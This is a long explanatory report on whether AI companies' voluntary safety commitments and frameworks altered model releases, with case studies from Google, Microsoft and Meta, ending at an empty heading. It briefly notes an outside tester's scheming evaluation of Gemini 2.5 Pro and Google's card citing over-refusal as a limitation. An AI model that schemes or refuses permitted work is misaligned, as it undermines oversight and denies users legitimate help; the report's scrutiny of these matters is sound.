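# Have Big Tech's AI Safety Commitments Changed What Gets Released?

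## What the companies promised and how to tell whether a promise changed a launch

Since 2023, companies that build frontier models have promised governments and the public that they will test these models for danger before release, publish the results and, in the worst case, withhold a model. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. The companies that made these promises include four of the largest technology companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) and two younger companies whose main business is AI (OpenAI and Anthropic).

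Most of what the companies promised is in two sets of voluntary commitments, one made to the White House in July 2023 and the other, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It is fairly easy to check whether a company published a document it had promised, but much harder to tell whether a promise ever stopped, delayed or scaled back a launch, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the promise.

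### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two of its eight commitments directly concern launches.

The companies promised to red-team all major public releases, using their own staff and outside experts. Red-teaming means attacking and probing a model to learn what harm it could do. The companies agreed to look in particular at whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, whether it can find and exploit software flaws, what it can do when connected to tools and physical systems, whether it can copy itself, and whether it is biased. They also promised to publish a report with every significant new public release, covering the safety tests, the model's important limitations, its effects on society,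 and the results of the adversarial tests used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

The remaining six promises are to share information about risks, guard model weights (the trained parameters, which are all anyone needs to run a copy), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, research social harms, and use AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

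None of the eight commitments sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop. The preamble says companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but it defines that duty as testing the products, having outsiders test them and publishing the results. A company could red-team a model, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model immediately without breaking any of the commitments.

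The July text was also narrow in scope, applying only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. A new model that only equalled GPT-4 was therefore not covered. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

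### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, go much further. Sixteen companies, including all four technology giants, agreed to them on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four amount to a procedure for deciding on a release. A company should assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It should set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how its safeguards will keep the risk below them. It should go ahead only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left once the safeguards are in place, stays below those thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system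 at all".

That clause comes closer than anything else in either text to a duty to withhold a model, and the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, put it near the top. But each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government, and decides whether the residual risk falls below them. No outside body has to agree. The only check is a sentence in the definitions requiring that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

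The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including governments. The companies may change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, agreed in the UK government release that companies should be open about how they honour their global commitments.

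Neither text sets a deadline for publishing a particular model's safety report. The missing deadline became important when UK lawmakers complained about Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. The European Union and California now have laws that rely on such documents.

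Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe what a complete one would contain, borrowing from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Reduced to the parts that affect a release, it runs like this:

1. The company names a harm, for example an amateur making a biological weapon, and works out what a model would have to be able to do to bring it about.
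2. It sets a threshold for that ability.
3. It tests the model, trying as hard as a determined attacker would to draw the ability out.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, the company applies the matching safeguards. These might be trained refusals, filters, monitoring, restricted access or tighter security around the weights.
5. It tests again with the safeguards on and estimates the residual risk.
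6. If the residual risk is acceptable, the model goes out. If it isn't, the company pauses until it has better safeguards.

The promise is an if-then rule, and it works only if both the condition and the requirement are definite. The condition "if the model gives meaningful help to an attacker" doesn't specify how much help is meaningful. A definite requirement might be that jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals, succeed less than 1% of the time. Stelling and colleagues give this example and report that no company has published such a requirement.

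In an assessment of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, which was the median. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%. Six signatories, including Mistral and Inflection, had published no framework.

Low marks against nuclear-industry standards are not very surprising in a field this young, and the audit allows for that. But the marks vary by criterion. The frameworks do comparatively well at describing how release decisions are made, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each getting 75% for saying who decides and on what basis. They do badly at binding the person who decides. No company scored above 50% on the commitment to stop if safeguards prove inadequate, and most scored 25% or less. Typically, a company says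 it will pause "as appropriate" or that it "may consider" a pause.

One argument for this flexibility is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against future abilities, and a rigid rule could turn out to be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues accept that the flexibility may be pragmatic. But if a framework permits a company either to launch or not to launch, outsiders can't tell from the company's decision whether the framework mattered.

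### Four questions and five outcomes

A launch can slip for any number of reasons, and a company can be cautious without having promised anyone that it would be. Four questions help to separate the cases where a promise did some work from the rest:

1. Did a written rule apply beforehand?
2. Did the launch's date, form or reach differ from what the company had planned?
3. Did the company cite the rule at the time, in a document that outsiders can check?
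4. Can other causes be excluded, such as weak performance, a shortage of computing infrastructure, legal trouble, competition or a wish for publicity?

The written rule has to be the version in force on the day of the launch. Identifying it is harder than it sounds because companies revise their frameworks and describe the revisions poorly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions commitment by commitment. For 64% of the material changes, a reader of the company's own account would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a vague pointer to the right area counts as disclosure. Across the twelve revisions Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

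Microsoft's 2026 revision did worst, leaving 18 of 21 material changes unidentified on the strict count. Meta's left 54 of 81 unidentified, though most of its changes were additions. Google DeepMind's latest revision did best, at 13 of 27, and strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, so even a version number may not establish which rule applied. Language models did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, and their codings differed most on whether an announcement was partial or full, so the strict percentage is less certain than it looks. Even so, a launch in March should be judged against the text as it stood in March.

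Showing that a company departed from its plan requires evidence of the plan. The best evidence is a public launch date. If there isn't one, the company's past practice can be used instead, as when a firm that has always let people download its models suddenly doesn't. This test is strict, and it would miss a company that took its framework seriously from the first day of a project, planned a cautious launch and carried it out exactly, because that company never departed from its plan.

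The citation has to date from the time of the decision. An executive who says a year later that safety held a model back may be telling the truth, but by then everyone knows how the launch turned out and which explanation makes the company look good.

Other causes are the hardest to rule out, since several factors affect most launches. If a model fails a safety test in the same month that it scores poorly on coding benchmarks, either or both could explain a delay. Often outsiders can conclude that the safety rule contributed, but not how much.

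Each launch has one of five outcomes. In an invented example, a company called Halden has announced that it will release its model Kestrel on 1 March with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters, alter them and keep them for good. Halden's framework, published a year earlier, forbids releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen unless safeguards bring the risk below a stated threshold. In February, tests show that Kestrel can give such guidance.

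| Outcome | What happens to the launch | What Halden does |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The company abandons the release | Cancels Kestrel |
| Delayed | The release comes later than planned | Retrains the model to remove the knowledge, tests it again and releases the weights on 1 June |
| Changed in form | The release comes on time, but to fewer people, through a narrower channel or with a safeguard that was not in the plan | Offers Kestrel on 1 March only through its own app (a closed release), or only to vetted laboratories (a restricted release) |
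| Documented only | The release goes as planned, and the company publishes evidence that it applied the rule | Releases the weights on 1 March with a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, which argues that the residual risk is acceptable |
| No visible effect | The release goes as planned, and the public record contains no trace of the rule | Releases the weights on 1 March and publishes nothing about the tests |

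The outcome describes what happened to the launch, but not what caused it. Suppose Halden delays Kestrel until June. If it posted a notice in February naming the clause and the test result, and nothing else was wrong with the model, there is a strong case that the promise caused the delay. If a rival had also just released something better, and the June version of Kestrel is much improved at programming, the promise deserves only part of the credit. If Halden posted nothing in February and its chief executive first mentioned pathogens in a September interview, the case is weak. If Halden had never published a framework, a delay on safety grounds would show that the company was careful, but not that a promise had changed the launch.

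"Documented only" can be a legitimate result. If a model's tests come back well under the threshold, the company applies the framework correctly by publishing the results and launching on schedule. But to outsiders, that launch looks much the same as one where the company had already decided to release the model and wrote the model card to fit that decision.

### Two biases in the record

If a team at Google or Amazon tests an unannounced model, dislikes the result and folds the project into the next one, the public has no way to see that a model was dropped. This could be the most common way that safety frameworks affect releases, and it would make the companies look less affected by their promises than they are.

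Companies also gain from advertising restraint, which can make their commitments look more effective than they are. A firm that announces it has held a model back looks responsible to regulators and suggests to customers and investors that it has built something remarkable. An ordinary engineering delay also looks better when the firm attributes it to safety. Publicised cases of restraint are therefore the easiest to find, but they also need the most checking.

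Nobody knows the size of either bias, so there is no reason to think they cancel out. Outside auditors have the same difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and a panel of seven experts grade AI companies, acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that the graders have to assume official reports are truthful.

### What the audits measured

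Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

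The average was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The four large technology companies came out in the upper part of the range, with marked differences underneath:

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Public reporting | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 77% | 67% | 86% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 71% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 86% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 71% | 0% |

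Protection of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. (The results section gives 23%. The difference comes down to Palantir, which has a zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.)

The indicator closest to launch decisions covers whether a company reported the adversarial testing it used to decide if a model was fit to deploy. Of the four companies, only Microsoft earned this point, though it did not earn the separate point for reporting its safety evaluations. Google was one of only two companies to earn credit for empowering its trust and safety staff, partly because it had made their assessments part of its pre-launch process. This is evidence of a procedure that could change a release, but it does not show that the procedure has ever done so.

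These scores measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have done the work for the others without publishing it and still scored zero. It may even be sensible for a company not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A point doesn't always reflect effort, either. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, several of them because they made no models that produce either.

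The audit is even less able to show what the companies would have done without the promise. It scores them at a single point in time, with no earlier measurement for comparison, and includes only signatories. Some of its results suggest that the promise added little. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and any company selling a model would do that without a promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies signed because of what they were already doing, and signing may have changed very little. The researchers propose that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did about it and how that differed from what they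 would have done anyway.

Audits from 2026 reveal more about the promises than about launches. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, and did not cover Microsoft or Amazon. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally when approaching a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Those pledges are the part of a framework most likely to stop a launch, and weakening one also makes it harder to show that a company has broken it.

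Government vetting may not make it easier to tell whether a commitment changed a launch. In August 2026 the White House and several large technology companies went over a draft framework for a new voluntary process to vet frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only invited companies would know the details. If a launch is delayed under that process, outsiders will be unable to check the delay against the framework's terms.

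## Products held back under general AI principles, 2018 to 2023

Large technology companies held back AI products on ethical grounds before they had promised governments anything. Between 2018 and June 2023, Google held back facial recognition, an image generator and a chatbot, Microsoft held back software that guesses emotions from faces, and Meta held back a speech model. These decisions came before the White House commitments of July 2023, so they give some idea of how cautious the companies were without such promises. If a company held a model back in 2025 much as it would have in 2022, the promises made in between may not have been the reason.

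Google's and Microsoft's written principles at the time covered every kind of AI product and set no thresholds like those in a safety framework.

### Facial recognition at Google and Microsoft

Google adopted its AI Principles in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned in May.

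The principles Google published that June set seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and building and testing AI for safety. They also listed four kinds of AI the company would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google called the principles "concrete standards", but most of them would be hard to apply that way. Where there was a material risk of harm, for example, the company would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google didn't explain in the text how to measure either one or who would weigh them.

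The first visible use of the principles came six months later, in a post mostly about screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand. Google said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose facial recognition APIs, which let other companies build face recognition into their own software, until it had dealt with "important technology and policy questions". It said the technology needed careful thought if its use was to fit the company's principles and avoid abuse. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported the statement the same day, 13 December. The privacy professionals' association IAPP noted that Kent Walker, the executive who wrote the post, did not say which questions needed answers or whether the hold covered police and military customers.

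Google cited a written rule when it announced its decision not to offer facial recognition through its cloud service. It is less clear whether the rule changed anything, because Google had never announced such a product. The best evidence that Google gave something up is that competitors were selling the technology, as Google itself pointed out. The company was also just emerging from the Maven protests, and selling facial recognition to the police would have risked more protests.

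Microsoft's case is easier to judge because its product was already on sale. Microsoft (2022) published its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its AI products, on 21 June 2022. The same day, it announced that its Face service would stop inferring people's emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers could not get these features from that day, and existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023. Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, but customers now had to apply and have their intended use approved. It also kept the withdrawn features for some accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people.

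The company explained that researchers do not agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between facial expressions and feelings varies across regions, demographic groups and uses. It also said customers could use the inferences to stereotype people or deny them services. In a passage that MSDynamicsWorld quotes, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, connected the decision to the Standard's "Fit for Purpose" goal, which has the company assess early on whether a system can validly do what it is supposed to do.

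This is the best documented of the five cases, but it has two weaknesses. Microsoft announced the new Standard and the withdrawal together, so it may have written the rule to fit a decision it had already made. Hill (2022) also reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that activists and academics had been criticizing this kind of software for years. That criticism, and the doubtful science behind the feature, probably made it easier to give up.

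### Imagen and Voicebox

In May 2022 Google researchers introduced Imagen, a model that turns a written description into a photorealistic image. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that human raters preferred its images to those of several rivals, including the version of DALL-E 2 that OpenAI had already opened to outside users. They decided not to release the code or a public demo.

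The paper gives several reasons for not releasing Imagen. People could use the model for harassment and misinformation. Its training data included about 400 million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a collection scraped from the web, in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Small internal tests suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than at drawing other things. When raters were asked whether a real photograph or Imagen's version looked more real, they chose Imagen's about 39% of the time overall and about 44% of the time when the pictures contained no people. Google Research said on the project's website, *Imagen*, that it would not release the model for public use "without further safeguards in place".

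Few companies explain a hold this fully when they make it. But the explanation doesn't cite the AI Principles, although its concern with bias closely matches one of them. Nothing suggests that Google had planned a launch, and the researchers described consumer applications as largely outside the scope of their work. Legal risk might explain the hold, since the researchers noted the dispute over whether people had consented to the use of their data. Weak performance is not a convincing explanation, because raters preferred the model to DALL-E 2.

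Meta's Voicebox model can copy the style of a voice from a two-second sample and speak in six languages. In June 2023, Meta said it was withholding the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). It instead published audio samples and a research paper, which described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

Meta cited the need to balance openness with responsibility but no written rule, so outsiders can't trace its decision to withhold Voicebox to a commitment. There is better evidence that Meta departed from its usual practice. As The Stack pointed out, the company had released its LLaMA language models to researchers four months earlier, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had committed to open-source AI. But Microsoft had already withheld its own voice-copying model, VALL-E, over the same danger, according to SiliconANGLE,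 so Meta may have been following what other companies did with this kind of model.

### LaMDA's three years inside Google

The finished system held back the longest was a chatbot. The fullest account of this is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article that 9to5Google (2023) dates to 7 March 2023.

Google first described the chatbot, then called Meena, in a research paper in early 2020. Its developers wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Google's leadership refused on the grounds that the chatbot didn't meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020.

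The team added data and computing power and renamed the system LaMDA. Pichai showed two prerecorded conversations with it at Google's conference in May 2021. Two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed to release a public demo and to add the system to Google Assistant. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demo. Pichai asked the pair to stay but did not promise them a release. They left in late 2021 to found Character, which released its own chatbots to the public the following year.

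Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it later fired. He said Google decided against it after he caused a controversy inside the company by concluding that LaMDA was sentient. Gizmodo reported that in August 2022 Google let users try LaMDA in a few controlled demos in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

If Nemade is right, the principles stopped a release that the chatbot's own developers had asked for, which would make LaMDA a stronger case than Imagen. But Google didn't give this reason publicly in 2020. The public heard it three years later from a former employee, after Google had announced it was about to release a chatbot. Google's spokesman said only that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and barred wider releases for various reasons.

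Some of those reasons probably had little to do with the principles. People familiar with Google told the Journal that executives feared for its reputation and its search advertising business, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. The Lemoine episode seems to reflect fear of embarrassment more than a failed safety test. Google says there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for people to use every day. That is also plausible, since people who had used tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

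None of the five cases passes all four of the questions set out earlier:

| Product | Written rule beforehand? | Departure from plan? | Rule cited at the time? | Other causes excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's facial recognition | Yes | Unknown, though rivals were selling it | Yes | No: the Maven protests |
| Microsoft's emotion inference | Unclear: new Standard published the same day | Yes, the product was on sale | Yes | No: doubtful science and years of criticism |
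| Imagen | Yes | No known launch plan | Reasons given, but no rule | No: possible legal risk |
| LaMDA | Yes | Yes, leadership refused its developers' request | Only inside the company | No: reputation and advertising |
| Voicebox | None cited | Probably, judging by Meta's past practice | Reason given, but no rule | No: Microsoft had also held back a voice model |

### ChatGPT and the release of Bard

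OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than two weeks later a panel of senior Google executives met to discuss the company's AI plans, and Pichai declared a "code red". In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation with plans to set up a fast track called the "Green Lane" for Google's fairness and ethics reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI.

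Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, and its new standard varied by product, according to Deccan Herald, which carried much of the Times story. For a version of its search engine with chatbot features, the priorities were getting facts right and ensuring safety. For other products, the company set a lower bar and would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Meta was under the same pressure, and its employees shared memos calling for faster AI approvals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

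Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) gives the most detailed account of how Google's reviews changed, drawing on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scored products for readiness in several categories. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles, told its members that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. She said products would still need 100% on child safety, but suggested that they might not have to reach 99% on fairness and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

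Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and gave it to a group of testers. That month, in an internal message viewed by nearly 7,000 people, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release because they feared Bard would make dangerous or false statements, according to a New York Times report that Business Insider (2023) summarised. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

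On 21 March Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. Users in the European Union had to wait until July. The launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, said that Google's AI Principles guided the work.

### Did competition override the principles?

The argument that competition led Google to release its chatbot rests mainly on timing. Google held the chatbot back for about three years, then released it within four months of ChatGPT's arrival. Its AI Principles had been in place since 2018, so a change in the principles can't explain the decision. According to Bloomberg, Google lowered its standard for applying them and then launched Bard over its own reviewers' objections. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much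 excitement about chatbots.

The other reading is that Google released a better and safer product than the one it had refused to release in 2020. LaMDA had more data and computing power than Meena, and Google said it had improved the system's safety and accuracy scores over the years. The LaMDA paper, which The Stack quotes, found that further training on selected examples made the model safer. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and Google limited the length of conversations, warned users about errors and used a sign-up list. Some Google employees told Bloomberg Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

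The text of the principles also supports an argument in Google's favour. In 2018 Google promised to consider, among other factors, whether a technology was unique or already generally available. Nobody else offered such a chatbot in 2020, but by 2023 people who wanted to misuse one could already use ChatGPT. On this view, Google could have applied the same rule faithfully in both years and reached opposite decisions. However, a rule like this restrains a company less once a competitor has released a similar product.

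Better safeguards help explain why Google could launch a chatbot at all, but not why it launched Bard in March 2023, when its own reviewers thought the product wasn't ready. Competition explains the timing much better. Google's AI principles may still have led it to add guardrails and limit access, although a company worried about its search business would have had reason to do both anyway. Bard was still unreliable. In an outside test reported by Fortune (2023), it went along with a false narrative 96 times, and only 18 of those replies gave any sign that the claim was in dispute. Google responded that Bard was an early experiment that could give inaccurate or inappropriate replies, and that the company would act against harmful content.

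The principles may also have had little effect on the decision to hold back LaMDA. If executives held it back mainly to protect advertising revenue, ChatGPT changed only the commercial calculation. For three years, caution and commercial interest both favored holding LaMDA back, so the delay is weak evidence of what the principles could do alone.

### What became of the products and the principles

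LaMDA reached the public as Bard, which Google later moved to newer models and renamed Gemini. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, the February 2023 post that announced Bard, Pichai also listed Imagen among the technologies Google was working to bring into its products. He didn't say whether Google had dealt with the training data problems that the researchers had given as a reason for withholding the model. That May, a year after the Imagen paper, Google began offering the model to selected cloud customers.

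Meta doesn't appear to have released Voicebox. Later in 2023 it introduced a successor, Audiobox, and offered selected researchers access. Maginative's *Meta Unveils Audiobox, A new foundation model for Custom Audio Generation* reported that the new model had audio watermarks and a voice authentication check. Meta then opened a public demo website. Maginative's *Meta Launches Audiobox Demo Website and Announces Grant Program* reported that users who wanted to use their own voice had to read a prompt aloud within 50 seconds, which makes it harder to submit a recording of somebody else. The technology therefore reached the public through Meta's own website, with safeguards that the Voicebox announcement had not mentioned.

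Google does not appear to have announced an end to its hold on general-purpose facial recognition. That hold may have outlasted the one on chatbots partly because of how Google organised its reviews. Bloomberg's sources said that in 2023 ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions that included Google Cloud products and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics. These two exceptions would each cover a facial recognition API but not a consumer chatbot.

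In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a company blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new text, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and still requires likely benefits to substantially outweigh foreseeable risks.

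No product discussed here is known to have gone on sale because of the change. But the deleted list contained the only outright bans in the principles, and its surveillance clause was the closest Google had to a written rule against selling facial recognition for mass monitoring. If Google Cloud sold the technology now, critics could no longer cite that clause and would have to argue about whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

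## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the complaint by UK lawmakers

When Google refused to release its first chatbot in 2020, it had not promised governments anything about how it would launch AI models. By the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so outsiders could check the launch against written promises. Google published no safety report with the model. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

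The lawmakers complained that Google had published too little about Gemini 2.5 Pro, too late, and had not disclosed who tested it. They did not claim that the model was too dangerous to release. Their complaint is easier to judge than most disputes about launches because the documents are dated.

### What Google published, and when

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in a blog post, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). He called it "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks" and reported that it had debuted in first place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Developers could use it that day in Google AI Studio, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. The post did not mention safety tests. Within days, *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the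 release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and contrasted it with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta, which published safety reports with their models.

Google soon opened the model to free users of Gemini, a group TIME put at hundreds of millions. The company explained on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

When Fortune reporters asked about the missing report, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model internally before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not say whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report a week later.

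Google then released the information in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Time since release | What Google put out | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | None | Launch post | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 16 April | 22 days | First model card | Mentioned, but no results | Not mentioned |
| 28 April | 34 days | Longer model card | Results | Mentioned, but not named |
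| June | 12 weeks or more | Technical report | Updated results | Work described, but no names |
| 29 August | 157 days | Statements to the press | Nothing new | UK AISI and three others named |

Google's pages confirm the dates of the launch and the first model card. The 28 April date comes from TIME and PauseAI, the campaign group behind the lawmakers' letter. Google's card shows only the date of its latest revision, 9 May.

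The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was seven pages long, plus a cover. Its safety results were five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In three, the new model broke Google's content rules 2 to 4 percentage points less often. The other two measured its tone when refusing requests and how well it followed instructions. Google gave no red-teaming results in the card and no findings on biological weapons or hacking. It said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused too often and sounded "preachy".

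Even these few numbers changed when Google scored the same model again with revised tests for the May card. The improvement on questions about images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, while the improvement on text grew from 3.6 to 7.

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported his two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have adopted a new policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users. Google told them that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

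In the first card, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and it added one to the card twelve days later. In its safety framework, Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an internal warning level below each one. If a model stays under the warning level, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the threshold.

In the 9 May revision of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google reported that the model had reached none of the thresholds but had passed the warning level for one, which concerns models that make major cyberattacks at least ten times cheaper. On a new hacking benchmark, the model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges, which Google set at the level of an experienced security professional. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. This was the most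 important safety finding about the model, and Google published nothing that revealed it for the first month.

The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025), published in June, gave the fullest account. A later version of the model solved 6 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges. The report also described the outside testers' work for the first time. Google paid a small set of civil society and commercial groups, gave them access for several weeks and let them choose their own methods and switch off the safety filters. One group found that the model was about as capable of scheming as the other models it had evaluated. Another had experts play attackers planning a chemical or biological mission, and found that the model's instructions were too broad to help them.

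The longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). The full version of the model became generally available on 17 June, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* documentation, so the gap was two weeks at most, not months as Nolan wrote. The public had been using earlier versions since March.

### The open letter

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) came out on 29 August. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their members of parliament asking them to sign. The letter had 60 signatories when it came out and now lists 63, from more than ten parties. The signatories sit in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They include former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft.

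Other companies had also been late with safety reports. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was worried about those cases too, but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. PauseAI also protested against the release outside DeepMind's headquarters, and called the protest its biggest yet.

UK lawmakers had no statute to cite. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the complaint, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. According to reports in February 2025, the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to align itself with the Trump administration.

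The signatories asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use.
2. Publish a timeline for when it will release safety reports on all future models.
3. State, for every release, which government agencies and independent groups tested the model, and when.

Their account was a little unfair to Google. They wrote that "a month later, only a minimal 'model card' appeared", though the first card took 22 days. They also left out the longer card and the technical report that Google had published before the letter. (TIME and Nolan misdated the Seoul summit, which took place in May 2024, not February.) But their complaint about the testers was still valid, because Google had not named any of them or disclosed whether a government was involved.

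### What the promises required

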